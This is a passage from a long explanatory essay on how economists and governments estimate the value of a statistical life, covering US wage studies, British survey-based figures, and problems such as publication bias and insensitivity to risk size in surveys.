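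The full set is also flawed because it contains about 15 estimates per study, many of them variations on the same regression, and more variations can't make up for studies that were never published. Authors may also have good reasons for preferring one estimate, such as better data or better controls. But the correction can also go too far, because a study of highly paid workers will tend to have both a larger VSL and a larger standard error, even if nobody has suppressed any results.

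The corrected averages therefore run from $1.1 million to $11.4 million, and the evidence doesn't clearly favour either end. Switching to surveys wouldn't avoid selective publication. *Publication Selection Biases in Stated Preference Estimates*, a meta-analysis of survey-based VSLs, attributes about 90% of their published average to it.

### The value of a year of life

Wage studies can also produce a value of a statistical life year (VSLY). The usual way is to spread a VSL over the years a worker can expect to live, giving later years less weight through a discount rate. If the rate is r and the worker has T years left:

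VSLY = VSL ÷ [(1 − (1 + r)^−T) / r]

With a VSL of $14.2 million and 40 years of life left, the value of a statistical life year (VSLY) is $355,000 with no discounting, about $614,000 at a discount rate of 3%, and $1.45 million at 10%.

Lawrence Solum's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026) reproduces the abstract of Viscusi's new estimates, which put the VSLY at $600,000 to $800,000, using death rates by industry and occupation and a 3% discount rate. Death rates adjusted for age give somewhat lower values. Estimating the value of a discounted life year directly from wages gave larger figures than dividing up a VSL. As in the example, the VSLY depends heavily on the discount rate. It more than doubles at 10% and is much lower without discounting.

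### How the US Department of Transportation reached $14.2 million

In 2008 the US Department of Transportation relied on five earlier studies, four of them meta-analyses, and arrived at a VSL of $5.8 million for 2007. It later decided that much of the research behind those studies had used weak data. For its *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (2013), the department consulted five economists, including Viscusi. All five recommended using only wage studies from the previous ten years that had sound statistical methods and drew on the census of workplace deaths.

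The department found 15 studies that used the census and dropped six. Two had implausibly high results: $21.7 million and $36.2 million in 2012 dollars. Another measured risk by occupation alone, which is less reliable than measuring it by industry. Two gave no overall figure, and the last covered only people who drive for a living.

The remaining nine ranged from $7.2 million to $12.8 million. Their simple average was $9.14 million, which the department rounded to $9.1 million. If it had kept the three rejected studies that gave an overall figure, the average would have been $12.4 million.

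Dropping the extreme results was sensible, but the average is less reliable than agreement among nine studies might suggest, because Viscusi wrote or co-wrote six of them and several use the same survey of workers. The department also did not correct for selective publication.

Since then, the department has kept the same studies and adjusted the figure each year for consumer prices and for the real earnings of the median full-time worker. It uses an income elasticity of 1.0, which means that the VSL rises by 1% when real earnings rise by 1%. Prices rose by roughly 40% between 2012 and 2025, which alone would have raised the figure to about $12.8 million. Growth in real earnings accounts for most of the rest of the increase to $14.2 million. The 2025 figure therefore still depends on the extra pay Americans received for dangerous work in the 1990s and early 2000s.

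The department places a higher value on benefits in later years because it expects people to become richer. The 2013 guidance increased the VSL by 1.07% for each future year, before discounting. A death prevented in 2042 would count as $12.5 million in 2012 dollars.

The department also told analysts to repeat their calculations with $5.2 million and $12.9 million, a range it took from the 2012 job-changer study and that includes the other eight estimates. Scaled up in proportion to the main figure, the range would be about $8.1 million to $20.1 million for 2025. Officials warned that it isn't a confidence interval and that they couldn't reliably estimate the probability of different values. The range also doesn't cover the dispute over selective publication, since Viscusi's corrected averages for the "best" estimates fall below it.

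### Should richer people have a higher official value?

The department gives every life the same value, regardless of the person's age, income or way of traveling. Its stated reasons are partly that its rules affect a broad mix of people and partly a matter of policy. But individuals clearly differ in how much they would pay to reduce their own risk of death, and income is one of the main reasons.

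Estimates of the income elasticity vary widely. A 2003 review by Viscusi and Joseph Aldy put it between 0.5 and 0.6, and the department used 0.55 until 2013. Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak later estimated 1.44 overall, with 2.24 for people with low incomes and 1.23 for those with high incomes. The department then chose 1.0 as a compromise. *Publication selection and the income elasticity* (Doucouliagos, Stanley and Viscusi, 2014) examined 101 estimates from 14 meta-analyses and, after correcting for selective publication, found an elasticity clearly below 1.

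The choice of elasticity makes little difference to the national figure, because real earnings have grown slowly. An elasticity of 0.5 would have given about $13.5 million for 2025 instead of $14.2 million. The effect on estimates for individuals is larger. If the official figure is right for someone on an average income, a person who earns half as much would have a VSL of $7.1 million with an elasticity of 1.0, and about $10 million with an elasticity of 0.5.

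Whether a government should use such differences depends partly on who pays. If bus passengers pay for a safety device through higher fares, valuing their lives at the national average could force poor passengers to buy more safety than they want. A single value is easier to defend if the device is funded from general taxation, because that objection is much weaker and a lower value would give poor passengers less protection.

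### Should the value depend on age?

In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), as a test, reduced the VSL by 37% for people over 65 in its analysis of the Clear Skies air-pollution plan. It based the reduction on British survey research. The agency dropped the reduction after a public outcry over the "senior discount".

Viscusi thinks the discount was also bad economics. He noticed that his son drove a topless Jeep Wrangler while he drove a car full of safety devices, which one would not expect if the VSL fell steadily with age. In his wage data, the VSL rises with age and then tapers off, and is higher at 65 than at 18. Applying this pattern to Clear Skies gives benefits close to those with no age adjustment.

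Multiplying a fixed VSLY by a person's remaining years gives a quite different answer. At $614,000 a year and a 3% discount rate, the VSL would be $5.2 million for someone with ten years left and $17 million for someone with 60. If Viscusi's age pattern is right, the VSLY must vary with age.

By contrast, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates products such as toys and furniture, told its analysts in April 2024 to test the effect of giving people under 18 twice the adult value, or $26 million. It withdrew this guidance in February 2026 and returned to one value for all ages (Federal Register, 2026).

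Some of the commission's reasons were legal or political. It wanted to follow the same practice as other agencies, and it feared that courts would strike down rules that depended on an unusual method. It also worried about appearing to inflate the benefits of regulation.

Its objections to the evidence were stronger. The doubling rested on four surveys, some of unrepresentative groups such as parents in Milan and Orlando. The surveys concerned deaths from illness, not dangerous products, and some of the differences between children and adults weren't statistically significant. Even a co-author of the review behind the policy had told the commission that the ratio was uncertain. The doubled value for minors would also drop by half on a person's 18th birthday, which makes little sense.

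This is a good case against doubling, but it doesn't show that a child's safety is worth the same as an adult's. Children don't earn wages from which to estimate how much money they would accept for facing danger, and someone else usually pays for their protection. Kniesner and Viscusi (2024) oppose both a premium for children and arbitrary discounts for older people. For policies that extend life only briefly, they recommend using the VSLY.

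### Vehicle safety standards, 1968–2019

The official value has a large effect on estimates of what past regulation achieved. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) assessed 52 years of federal safety standards for cars and light trucks in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, written for the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. They counted the cost of the equipment and of the extra fuel needed to carry its weight, and estimated that the technology had saved over 860,000 lives.

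In 2019 dollars, the benefits came to $17.3 trillion and the costs to $1.05 trillion, a ratio of about 16 to 1. The researchers valued each death prevented in 2019 at $11.26 million, of which $9.65 million was for lost quality of life. The rest covered items such as lost earnings, lost household work and legal costs. They valued injuries in a similar way.

If quality of life is given no value, the benefits fall to $3.7 trillion, which is still more than three times the cost of the standards. Nearly four-fifths of the full estimate depends on values derived from willingness to pay. The benefits would be about $7 trillion if a death were valued at $4 million in all, close to the low corrected averages in Viscusi's table, and the quality-of-life values for injuries were reduced in proportion.

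Manufacturers installed some of the equipment voluntarily, so Simons and colleagues attribute only $10.9 trillion of the benefits and $0.59 trillion of the costs to the standards themselves. Some of the gain also came from greater seat belt use, which rose from under 15% in 1983 to over 80% by 2007. The researchers left out the cost of the campaigns that encouraged it.

The VSL matters more for deciding on a single new rule than for judging the whole programme. Seat belts and electronic stability control, which helps drivers avoid skids, produced the largest safety gains, and those gains could make the programme look worthwhile even if other standards cost more than they were worth. A device that costs $10 million for each life it saves would be justified at a VSL of $14.2 million but not at $4 million.

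## Estimating the value from surveys, and the British official figure

British transport officials decided in 1980 to estimate the value by surveying the public instead of studying wages. Jones-Lee and Spackman (2013), in *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*, explain that a survey can cover the whole population, including people without paid work, and that an interviewer can see whether someone has understood the question. Wage studies also assume that market forces, not unions, set pay. Some officials still doubted that the public could make sense of such small risks, and much later work on survey design tries to get round that problem.

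### Asking for a price directly

Contingent valuation is a survey method in which researchers ask people what they would pay for a described good. Jones-Lee and the psychologist Max Hammerton designed the first large survey of this kind on the risk of death and published the results with Peter Philips in 1985. Interviewers questioned a national sample in the summer of 1982 and obtained 1,103 usable questionnaires.

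In one question, the respondent imagines buying a car. A driver's risk of dying in a crash is 10 in 100,000 a year, which the interviewer illustrates by blacking out squares on a sheet of graph paper with 100,000 squares. The respondent is asked how much extra she would pay for a safety feature that halves the risk, to 5 in 100,000, and for one that cuts it by a fifth, to 8 in 100,000. An answer of £50 for halving the risk implies a VSL of £1 million.

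In another question, the respondent imagines a coach journey abroad for which somebody else has paid the standard fare. The coach has a fatal risk of 8 in 100,000, and she says how much of her own money she would add to travel on a safer one. The table shows the VSLs that these answers imply, in 1982 prices.

| Question | Cut in risk | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coach fare | 4 in 100,000 | £1,600,000 | £1,240,000 |
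| Coach fare | 7 in 100,000 | £1,390,000 | £720,000 |
| Car safety feature | 2 in 100,000 | £2,210,000 | £770,000 |
| Car safety feature | 5 in 100,000 | £1,210,000 | £500,000 |

The means are higher than the medians because some people named large sums. In theory the mean is the right figure to use, since the VSL is the total a group would pay divided by the number of deaths the payment would prevent. The median is closer to what a typical respondent would pay.

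The smaller cuts in risk also imply higher VSLs, because many people offered about the same amount for a small cut as for a larger one. The average payment for the car feature rose only from about £44 to £60 when the cut in risk was two and a half times as large. Differently worded questions in the same survey gave values from £280,000 to £7.35 million. In a test of basic understanding, 47% of respondents gave the wrong answer when asked whether they would rather cut a risk from 2 to 1 in 100,000 or from 20 to 15 in 100,000.

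Even so, every figure in the table was far above the roughly £140,000 that the Department of Transport then used, which it had calculated mainly from lost output. Officials argued about the results for years, and in 1987 they asked one of the department's economists, M. Q. Dalvi, to review the evidence. He acknowledged that the survey's medians implied a value of about £800,000, including £30,000 for lost output and other direct costs. But he recommended £500,000, and the department adopted it in 1988. His main reason was that a higher figure would have shifted road spending from saving time towards saving lives. That is a reason for caution in setting budgets, but it is not evidence of what people would pay for safety.

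### Chaining an injury to a death

A more serious problem with direct questions appeared in 1991, when interviewers asked 414 people what they would pay to reduce their risk of various road injuries. On average, the answers implied a higher value for preventing six injuries that heal within a few months than for preventing one death, a result Jones-Lee and Spackman call "simply not credible".

Another 409 people answered a standard gamble, a question that didn't mention money. They imagined that they had the injury and could take a treatment that would either cure it at once or kill them, and they gave the highest risk of death they would accept. Their answers implied that the injury was about 2% as bad as death, which is much more plausible. But the gamble also had a weakness, because three-quarters of respondents refused any risk of death to escape a somewhat slower-healing injury.

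Carthy, Chilton and colleagues (1998), in *On the Contingent Valuation of Safety and the Safety of Contingent Valuation*, combined the two kinds of question in a "chained" approach to break the trade-off between money and the risk of death into steps that people could manage. The researchers themselves interviewed 167 people in Newcastle, York, Brighton and Bangor in late 1997.

A respondent first imagines a road injury that will certainly heal but may take a year or more. She gives the most she would pay for a quick and complete cure, and the least compensation that would make up for the injury. Then she imagines choosing between two hospital treatments. The usual one leaves her with the injury and also carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. The alternative restores her to normal health if it works and kills her if it fails. She gives the highest risk of failure at which she would still choose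 the alternative. Because both treatments carry some risk, fewer people refuse to gamble.

Suppose she would pay £5,000 for the cure, would want £10,000 to put up with the injury, and would accept a failure risk of 11 in 1,000. The first step is to find the value of preventing one statistical injury, the injury's equivalent of a VSL, which lies between her two prices. With logarithmic utility, it is 1.39 times her willingness to pay, or about £6,900. Another common utility curve gives 1.33 times, or about £6,700, so the choice of curve makes little difference here.

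The second step is to find how much worse death is than the injury. By choosing the alternative treatment, she accepts an extra 10 in 1,000 risk of death to escape a 999 in 1,000 chance of the injury. Death must therefore be about 100 times as bad. If r is the highest failure risk she would accept, then:

VSL = (value of preventing one injury) × 0.999 / (r − 0.001)

Multiplying £6,900 by 100 gives a VSL of about £690,000. The calculation assumes that she follows expected utility theory and that the injury wouldn't change how much an extra pound is worth to her. The second assumption is one reason to ask about an injury that heals.

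The respondent never has to put a price on a tiny risk, but the result still depends on tiny differences in the failure risk she accepts. If she had accepted a risk of only 3 in 1,000, her VSL would be £3.5 million, and at 2 in 1,000 it would be £6.9 million. Few people can say so exactly what risk they would accept from a treatment they have never faced.

On average, respondents in the 1997 interviews would pay £5,258 for the cure, want £33,746 in compensation and accept a 4.1% risk of death. Chaining these averages with logarithmic utility gives a VSL of just under £300,000. Carthy and colleagues instead chained each person's answers separately and averaged the results, which gave about £1 million after they removed a couple of extreme cases. This figure is higher because people who would accept hardly any extra risk have very high individual values, which pull up the mean. The median was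 about a third of the mean.

### Choosing between routes

In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between options that differ in price, risk and other features. Researchers infer from these choices how much people would pay to reduce their risk, so nobody has to name a price. Schoeters, Large and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Economic valuation of preventing fatal and serious road injuries*, surveying 8,002 people in Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands who had driven on a motorway in the past year.

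Each respondent imagined driving alone for 50 km on a motorway and made eight choices, each between two routes. The routes cost between €5.50 and €10 and took between 28 and 52 minutes. The screen also showed how many drivers died on each route in a year (1 to 22) and how many were seriously injured (3 to 138), out of 20 million trips. The instructions described the danger as being hit by another driver, so that people wouldn't assume they could avoid it by driving carefully.

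The researchers then estimated how much each feature counted against a route. In their preferred model, the average weights give each route this score:

score = −0.240·(cost in euros) − 0.065·(minutes) − 0.074·(deaths) − 0.011·(serious injuries)

If route A's score exceeds route B's by d, the model predicts that someone with these weights will choose A with probability 1/(1 + e^−d). Suppose A costs €1.50 more than B and has seven fewer deaths a year, but is otherwise identical. The extra cost lowers A's score by 0.36 and the extra safety raises it by 0.52, so the predicted probability of choosing A is about 54%.

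The VSL comes from the ratio of the weights for deaths and cost. Dividing 0.074 by 0.240 shows that one fewer death a year is worth about €0.31 to each driver on each trip. Over 20 million trips, that adds up to a VSL of about €6.2 million. The same method gives values for serious injuries and time.

| Country | VSL | Preventing one serious injury | One hour of travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | €5.94 million | €0.94 million | €17.20 |
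| France | €5.35 million | €0.83 million | €12.90 |
| Germany | €7.35 million | €1.10 million | €19.00 |
| Netherlands | €6.29 million | €0.98 million | €16.40 |
| All four | €6.19 million | €0.95 million | €16.10 |

Schoeters and colleagues suggest that the French may have paid more attention to cost because they are used to toll roads. Differences in income or in attitudes to risk could also explain the gap.

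Not everyone traded one feature against another as the model assumes. One of the eight choices included a clearly worse route, and the researchers dropped the 445 people who picked it. A third of the rest always decided by a single feature, such as the shortest time. Some of them may have cared strongly about that feature, so the researchers kept 483 who seemed to have strong preferences and dropped the other 2,030. Putting all 2,030 back raised the VSL only to €6.35 million.

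The estimate is less robust to the choice of numbers shown on the screen. The imaginary routes differed in safety far more than real motorways do, and about a third of the final sample found parts of the scenarios unrealistic. The researchers also chose the steps in cost and risk to balance at a VSL of about €4.6 million, a figure from earlier research. They recommend testing whether different steps would change the estimate. Their estimates are well above the official values in all four countries and towards the top of the range from similar experiments, about €0.5 million to €7.3 million.

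### What the British figure contains

The official British value of preventing a fatality (VPF) is still based on the 1997 interviews. They gave a figure of £1 million, only a little above the £902,500 that the government was already using. The Department for Transport has since raised the figure each year in line with prices and output per head, and by the early 2020s it had reached about £2 million. The value of preventing a serious injury was then a little over £200,000.

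Willingness to pay makes up most of the VPF, and the rest covers medical costs and lost output. *Improving our Understanding of the Cost of Injuries on the Road* (But, 2021) explains how analysts calculate lost output. They start with average earnings for the victim's age group and adjust for the chance that the victim would have been alive and working in each later year. They assume earnings grow by 2% a year, and they discount them at 6%. Finally, they subtract 80% for the victim's own consumption, because people already count the enjoyment of their future spending when they say what they would pay to stay alive.

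This part of the calculation dates from 1993 and is out of date, according to But. A 16-year-old's earnings are likely to grow much faster than 2% a year, and the Treasury now recommends a discount rate of 3.5%. Updating either figure would increase the value of a young person's lost output. However, households now spend about 95% of their income, and using that share would cut net output from £20 to £5 for every £100 earned. He would prefer not to subtract consumption at all, since one person's spending is another's wage. That would count the victim's enjoyment of consumption twice, unless the willingness-to-pay part were reduced to match.

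Officials still rely on the 1997 interviews partly because they have nothing ready to replace them. *A scoping study on the valuation of risks to life and health*, by Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, reviewed the alternatives for the Health and Safety Executive, mainly to find a better VSLY. It found that existing British studies were too few and too different from one another to supply one. Britain also lacked suitable data on what people actually do.

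The £60,000 that the Treasury recommends for an extra year of life is based on the same interviews. The researchers interviewed 167 people but could use the answers of only 135, so a very small group influences a large amount of public spending.

### A replication and a rival method

In *The Value of Statistical Life for Adults and Children* (2019), Balmford, Bateman and colleagues carried out the first large replication of the chained approach, with a national sample of 996 parents. They compared the usual single chain with a double chain, in which respondents compare a minor illness with a major one, and then the major illness with death.

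If someone regards the minor illness as a tenth as bad as the major one, and the major one as a tenth as bad as death, she should regard the minor illness as a hundredth as bad as death. Both chains would then give the same VSL. But if she exaggerates each comparison a little, the double chain multiplies the errors.

Balmford and colleagues saw many advantages in chaining over direct questions, but their test revealed anomalies in the estimates, and they concluded that nobody yet has a robust method. The 1997 answers had also shown problems. Different chains produced substantially different values, and about 18% of respondents wanted less money to suffer the injury than they would have paid to be rid of it, which contradicts the theory behind the calculation.

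Philip Thomas, a professor at the University of Bristol, goes further and argues that the VPF is invalid and far too low. He thinks such a survey needs at least 2,000 people to be as precise as British opinion polls usually are, according to the University of Bristol's *Fatal flaws in UK Government’s price of a life*. He and Geoffrey Vaughan also criticised how the researchers interpreted the answers. The survey team defended its work in *Response to 'Testing the validity of the "value of prevented fatality" (VPF)'* (Chilton, Covey and colleagues, 2015), and Thomas and Vaughan replied in the same journal with *Testing the validity of the “value of a prevented fatality” (VPF)* (2015).

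Thomas is right that 135 people are too few for a precise average, especially when a handful of them can change it so much. But a small sample can give an average that is too high or too low, so the small sample isn't evidence that the true value is higher.

His alternative is the J-value, which is the cost of a safety measure divided by the most that the resulting gain in life expectancy would justify spending. A J-value above 1 means the measure costs too much. Thomas calculates that maximum from actuarial and economic data, without asking anyone what they would pay. PolicyBristol's *Calculating the value of human life* (2018) recommends the method for all British cost–benefit analyses of health and safety. In 2019 The London Economic, a news site, reported that the method would put the value of preventing a death at £8.59 million, compared with the government's figure of £1.8 million at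 the time.

The J-value avoids the problems of the 1997 survey, but it relies on an assumption about how people trade income against length of life. That makes it a doubtful replacement for a figure meant to reflect what people would choose to pay. The four-country experiment is better evidence that the VPF may be too low, because it asked people to choose and found values about three times as high. But those choices were hypothetical too, and the experiment didn't include anyone in Britain.

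The government planned to run a new survey. In the scoping study, Chilton and colleagues recommended another chained survey, with a sample that represents different ages, incomes and regions. They suggested letting people spread their payments over five or ten years, so that their available cash would limit their answers less. They also warned that chaining magnifies the effect of vague preferences, and called for extensive piloting. Two of them, Susan Chilton and Jones-Lee, had helped to design the 1997 survey, so their preference for the method is not surprising. The COVID-19 pandemic then put the project on hold, and it had not restarted when Jones-Lee died in February 2021.

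### Which vehicle safety technologies to require

The European Union requires new vehicles to have a range of safety technologies, and the British government has considered doing the same. In *Cost and benefit analysis of new vehicle safety technologies*, a report for the Department for Transport, the research company TRL estimated the costs and benefits of requiring up to 19 of these technologies in new cars, vans, lorries, buses and coaches in Great Britain. Seidl, Smith and colleagues completed the report in March 2024, and TRL published it in January 2026.

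The analysis compares seven packages with what would happen if manufacturers continued to fit the equipment voluntarily. It counts only the additional costs and benefits from 2025 to 2039, because many manufacturers would fit the equipment anyway to meet the EU's rules.

Every package had benefits at least 4.3 times its costs. Requiring all 19 technologies would prevent about 14,400 deaths and serious injuries, with benefits 5.4 times the costs. A package of 11 would prevent only about 460 fewer and had the highest ratio, 5.7. Intelligent speed assistance contributed the most of any single technology, and on its own would prevent about 5,500 deaths and serious injuries. It warns drivers who exceed the speed limit or slows the car down, and drivers can override it.

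Seidl and colleagues found in an addendum that the full package would still be worth 5.4 times its cost without the requirement to make vehicles ready for alcohol interlocks, which stop a drunk driver from starting the engine.

The results depend on both the VPF and how the analysts discount future benefits. Following Treasury guidance, they discounted the willingness-to-pay part of each casualty's value at 1.5% a year and everything else at 3.5%. For a life saved in 2039, the willingness-to-pay part therefore counts for about 81% of what it would in 2025, compared with 62% at the higher rate.

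The packages would be worth requiring at any plausible VPF, since halving every benefit would still leave each with benefits of more than twice its cost. The official figure matters more for individual technologies. Three of the 19 would cost more than they were worth if the government required them separately: a better direct view from the cabs of large vehicles, with benefits of 0.7 times the cost; protection in side impacts with poles, at 0.6; and protection for pedestrians who hit the windscreen, at 0.3. If Thomas's £8.59 million replaced a VPF of £1.8 million, and the other benefits rose in proportion, all three would be worth requiring, with even the windscreen protection having benefits of about 1.4 times its cost.

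## How the wording of the question changes the answer

Suppose people would pay $100 for a device that cuts their risk of death by 1 in 10,000. Their VSL is then $1 million. If the same people would also pay $100 for a cut of only 1 in 100,000, their VSL is $10 million. The VSL is ten times higher only because the researcher asked about a smaller reduction in risk.

Scope sensitivity is how much the amount people say they would pay rises with the size of the risk reduction. For small risks, expected utility theory predicts that this amount rises almost in proportion to the reduction.

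### Paying the same for more safety

The amounts people say they would pay in surveys rarely come close to rising in proportion to the cut in risk. James Hammitt, a Harvard economist, and his colleague John Graham looked for every contingent valuation study since 1980 that asked people to value a numerical cut in a health risk. They found 25, of which 14 reported how payments varied with the size of the cut. Payments rose by a statistically significant amount in 11 of the 14, but always much less than proportionally.

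In a 2000 essay that the EPA reprinted, Hammitt notes that 42% of respondents to the 1982 British survey offered the same amount for a larger and a smaller cut in the risk of a coach journey. Another 8% offered more for the smaller cut.

Hammitt and Graham's own survey, about air bags, also found that the amount people offered to pay rose much less than in proportion to the cut in risk. People offered 23% more for a cut twice as large. When the starting risk was higher, they offered 6% more for a cut one and a half times as large. Alan Krupnick and his co-authors summarise the survey in a paper in EPA's *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues* (1999).

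Economists use the term "embedding" when people would pay about the same for part of something as for the whole. Morrison (2000), in *Embedding and Substitution in Willingness to Pay*, found it in the 1991 British survey of road injuries, in which people valued a car safety feature. On average they offered only 20% more to cut the risk of a disabling injury by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000. A popular explanation for embedding is that people who pay towards a public project are buying a "warm glow", the satisfaction of helping a good cause, which doesn't depend on how much good the project does. But the safety feature would have protected only the person paying for it, so there was no good cause to support.

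Morrison proposes that each payment has a general part, which is the same for any similar product, and a specific part. For example, someone might pay £45 for having any such feature and £5 for each 4 in 100,000 of risk removed. That person would pay £50 for a cut of 4 in 100,000 and £60, or 20% more, for a cut of 12 in 100,000. This makes the answers consistent, but they still don't give a single VSL, because the payment per unit of risk is two and a half times as high for the smaller cut.

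More time to think doesn't seem to solve the problem. Before developing the chained method, British researchers let people discuss safety in focus groups, then asked them directly how much they would pay for safety improvements. Respondents could also revise their answers once they saw the overall pattern. The amounts they gave still hardly changed with the size of the improvement.

### Showing the risk in pictures

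In Hammitt and Graham's survey, 32% of respondents didn't know that 5 in 100,000 is less than 1 in 10,000. Krupnick and his co-authors think researchers can largely prevent this mistake by using the same denominator throughout.

Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001) tested whether pictures help people value reductions in risk. They posted materials to a national sample of Americans and then interviewed 1,104 of them by telephone about buying a side-impact air bag. Some were told that the air bag would cut their annual risk of dying in a crash from 2.5 to 1.5 in 10,000, and others were told that it would cut the risk from 2 to 1.5 in 10,000, half the reduction.

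One group received a sheet printed with 25,000 dots. Two groups received a risk ladder, which places the risk on a scale beside more familiar dangers such as lightning and house fires. The scale was linear for one group and logarithmic for the other. The last group received no picture. Hammitt's EPA essay gives the median payments.

| Visual aid | Cut of 5 in 100,000 | Cut of 10 in 100,000 | Ratio | Implied VSLs |
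|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $232 | $256 | 1.10 | $4.6 million and $2.6 million |
| Linear ladder | $279 | $383 | 1.37 | $5.6 million and $3.8 million |
| Logarithmic ladder | $207 | $342 | 1.65 | $4.1 million and $3.4 million |
| Dots | $159 | $306 | 1.93 | $3.2 million and $3.1 million |

People who saw the dots would pay almost twice as much for twice the reduction in risk, so the VSL hardly depended on the size of the reduction offered. Corso and colleagues concluded that payments rose with the size of the reduction for all three visual aids, but were consistent with being proportional to it only for the dots and the logarithmic ladder.

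This is good evidence that a survey can pass the test, but it is less precise than it looks in the table. Each group had fewer than 300 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the dots ratio runs from about 1.3 to 2.9. The difference between the dots group and the group with no picture is not quite statistically significant.

Some ways of explaining small risks don't make the amount people would pay depend more on the size of the risk reduction. Hammitt and Graham compared a risk of 20 in 100,000 to 105 minutes in a year, and the comparison made no difference. Showing the risk as an array of dots doesn't always help either. In a survey about deaths from cardiac arrest, people who saw the dots would pay less for the larger cut in risk than for the smaller one.

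Rizzi and Ortuzar (2003), in *Road Safety Valuation under a Stated Choice Framework*, doubt that trading money against tiny probabilities much resembles real choices, in which people weigh several features of a product together. The four-country motorway experiment was closer to a real choice.

### Does skill with probability help?

If people misread probabilities, those who are better at reasoning about them should give better answers. Andersson and Svensson (2007), in *Cognitive Ability and Scale Bias in the Contingent Valuation Method*, gave 200 Swedish students a five-minute test of logic, arithmetic and probability. Each student then said how much they would pay to travel with a safer bus company, once for a cut in the annual risk of death of 4 in 100,000 and once for a cut of 6 in 100,000.

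More than a third of the students (36.5%) showed no scope sensitivity, meaning they did not offer more for a larger cut in risk. Of those who scored 11 or more out of 17 on the test, 77% offered more for the larger cut, compared with 59% of those who scored lower. The ratio of the high scorers' payments was also closer to the expected 1.5. Scores on the probability questions predicted this better than scores on the arithmetic questions.

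High scorers may simply have been trying harder. Andersson and Svensson think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because effort should have helped with every part of the test. Even among the high scorers, almost a quarter did not offer to pay more for the larger cut in risk.

### The same cut from different products

In surveys, people have usually said they would pay more for safety they buy for themselves than for safety provided to everyone. Andersson and Svensson cite two earlier Swedish examples. In one, the VSL was 48.7 million kronor for private safety and 36.2 million for public safety, and in the other it was 53.2 million and 20.2 million. But such comparisons often change the product as well as the provider, so it is hard to know which change people are responding to.

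In *The value of safety or the value of the good?*, Andersson Järnberg, Andrén and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these two values. They surveyed 2,667 Swedes in December 2021, about 13% of those they invited. Each person valued four of eight measures to protect pedestrians and cyclists. People would pay for public measures through a monthly tax and for private ones out of their own pockets. Half read that each measure would cut the risk of a serious accident by 50%, and the other half read 10%. The table shows the answers for a 50% cut.

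| Measure | Mean monthly payment (kronor) | Share who would pay nothing | Mean among those who would pay (kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private: lights for bicycle, helmet or clothes | 18.8 | 20% | 23.6 |
| Private: studded tyres or shoes | 18.4 | 26% | 27.5 |
| Private: phone app that alerts cars | 7.9 | 54% | 17.0 |
| Public: separate lanes for walking and cycling | 13.0 | 32% | 19.3 |
| Public: better lighting on paths | 12.9 | 23% | 16.7 |
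| Public: sensors at junctions that warn drivers | 12.3 | 31% | 17.7 |
| Public: anti-slip treatment of paths | 11.8 | 29% | 16.7 |
| Public: phone app that alerts cars | 10.8 | 38% | 17.5 |

The stated cut in risk was the same for every measure, yet people would pay more than twice as much for personal lights as for the private app. They also preferred the private measures for lighting and preventing slips. But studded shoes and a treated path are different products, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of who provides the safety measure.

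The comparison is cleaner for the app, and people preferred the public version. Nearly all of the difference arises because more people would pay nothing for the private app. Those who would pay something offered about 17 kronor for either version. Andersson Järnberg and colleagues tentatively suggest that people trust an app from the authorities more than one from a company.

When the researchers left out answers of zero that they classed as protests, the difference between the two apps was no longer statistically significant. But they counted "I don't believe the measure has any effect for anyone" as a protest, even though someone who believes that has a good reason to pay nothing.

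The size of the cut had no detectable effect on how much people offered to pay. People who read about a 50% cut offered about 0.3 kronor a month less than people who read about a 10% cut, with a margin of error of about 1.7 kronor. If payments were proportional to the cut, they would have offered five times as much.

The survey described a 50% cut as a drop from 20 to 10 serious accidents a year in a city of 10,000 people. At 12.9 kronor per person a month for better path lighting, the value of preventing one serious accident is about 155,000 kronor. If people would pay the same for a 10% cut, the value is about 775,000 kronor.

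### Order, format and anchors

The order of the questions had a large effect on how much people offered to pay in the Örebro survey. On average, they offered about 5 kronor a month less for a measure when it came second instead of first, and about 10 kronor less when it came fourth. They may have felt that they had already spent some of their money on the earlier measures. Order had less effect on which measures they preferred. When Andersson Järnberg and colleagues used only each person's first answer, the private app still ranked last and the other two private measures still ranked highest.

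The form of the answer can matter too. When an open question requires people to name their own figure, many say zero. A yes-or-no question about a given price is easier to answer, but the price can act as an anchor and pull answers towards it. In a 2006 survey about skin cancer that Andersson and Svensson cite, people who answered yes-or-no questions said they would pay more for a larger cut in risk, while those who answered open questions did not.

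Krupnick and his co-authors suspect that surveys often produce plausible VSLs because the questions contain hints about how much to pay. The 1982 coach question, for example, gave respondents an imaginary £200 for the trip. However, people don't respond to every number in a question. Andersson and Svensson told half their students that an annual bus pass cost 3,000 kronor and the other half that it cost 4,200, and found no significant difference in what the two groups would pay for safety.

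An upper limit on answers can also hide scope sensitivity, because someone who has already chosen the highest amount can't offer more for a larger cut in risk. The 1991 British survey recorded any answer above £500 as £501, which may have contributed to its result. An upper limit is a poor explanation for the Örebro result, since the answers there went up to "more than 100 kronor" a month and the averages were below 20.

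### Paying and accepting

In the 1997 British interviews, people on average wanted more than six times as much money to put up with a road injury as they would have paid to be cured of it. Limited wealth can't plausibly explain this gap, because with logarithmic utility, a person would give both average answers only if they had about £6,200 to spend over the rest of their life.

These questions concerned an injury that was certain to happen, so they don't directly measure the gap for a small risk of death. The study of American workers who changed jobs did examine such risks and found no significant gap. Workers deal with real wages and can learn from experience, whereas few people have had to name a price for being injured.

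A common explanation for gaps in surveys is the endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more once they own it. It leads them to demand a high price for giving up their health, and also makes them reluctant to give up their money. Morrison argues that this reluctance to give up money may also contribute to embedding, by making each further payment for safety harder to make.

### Cancer, crashes and other causes of death

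People may also put different values on avoiding different kinds of death. Someone can pay more to reduce her risk of dying from cancer than from a crash without contradicting the theory, provided that she would pay about twice as much for twice the cut in either risk.

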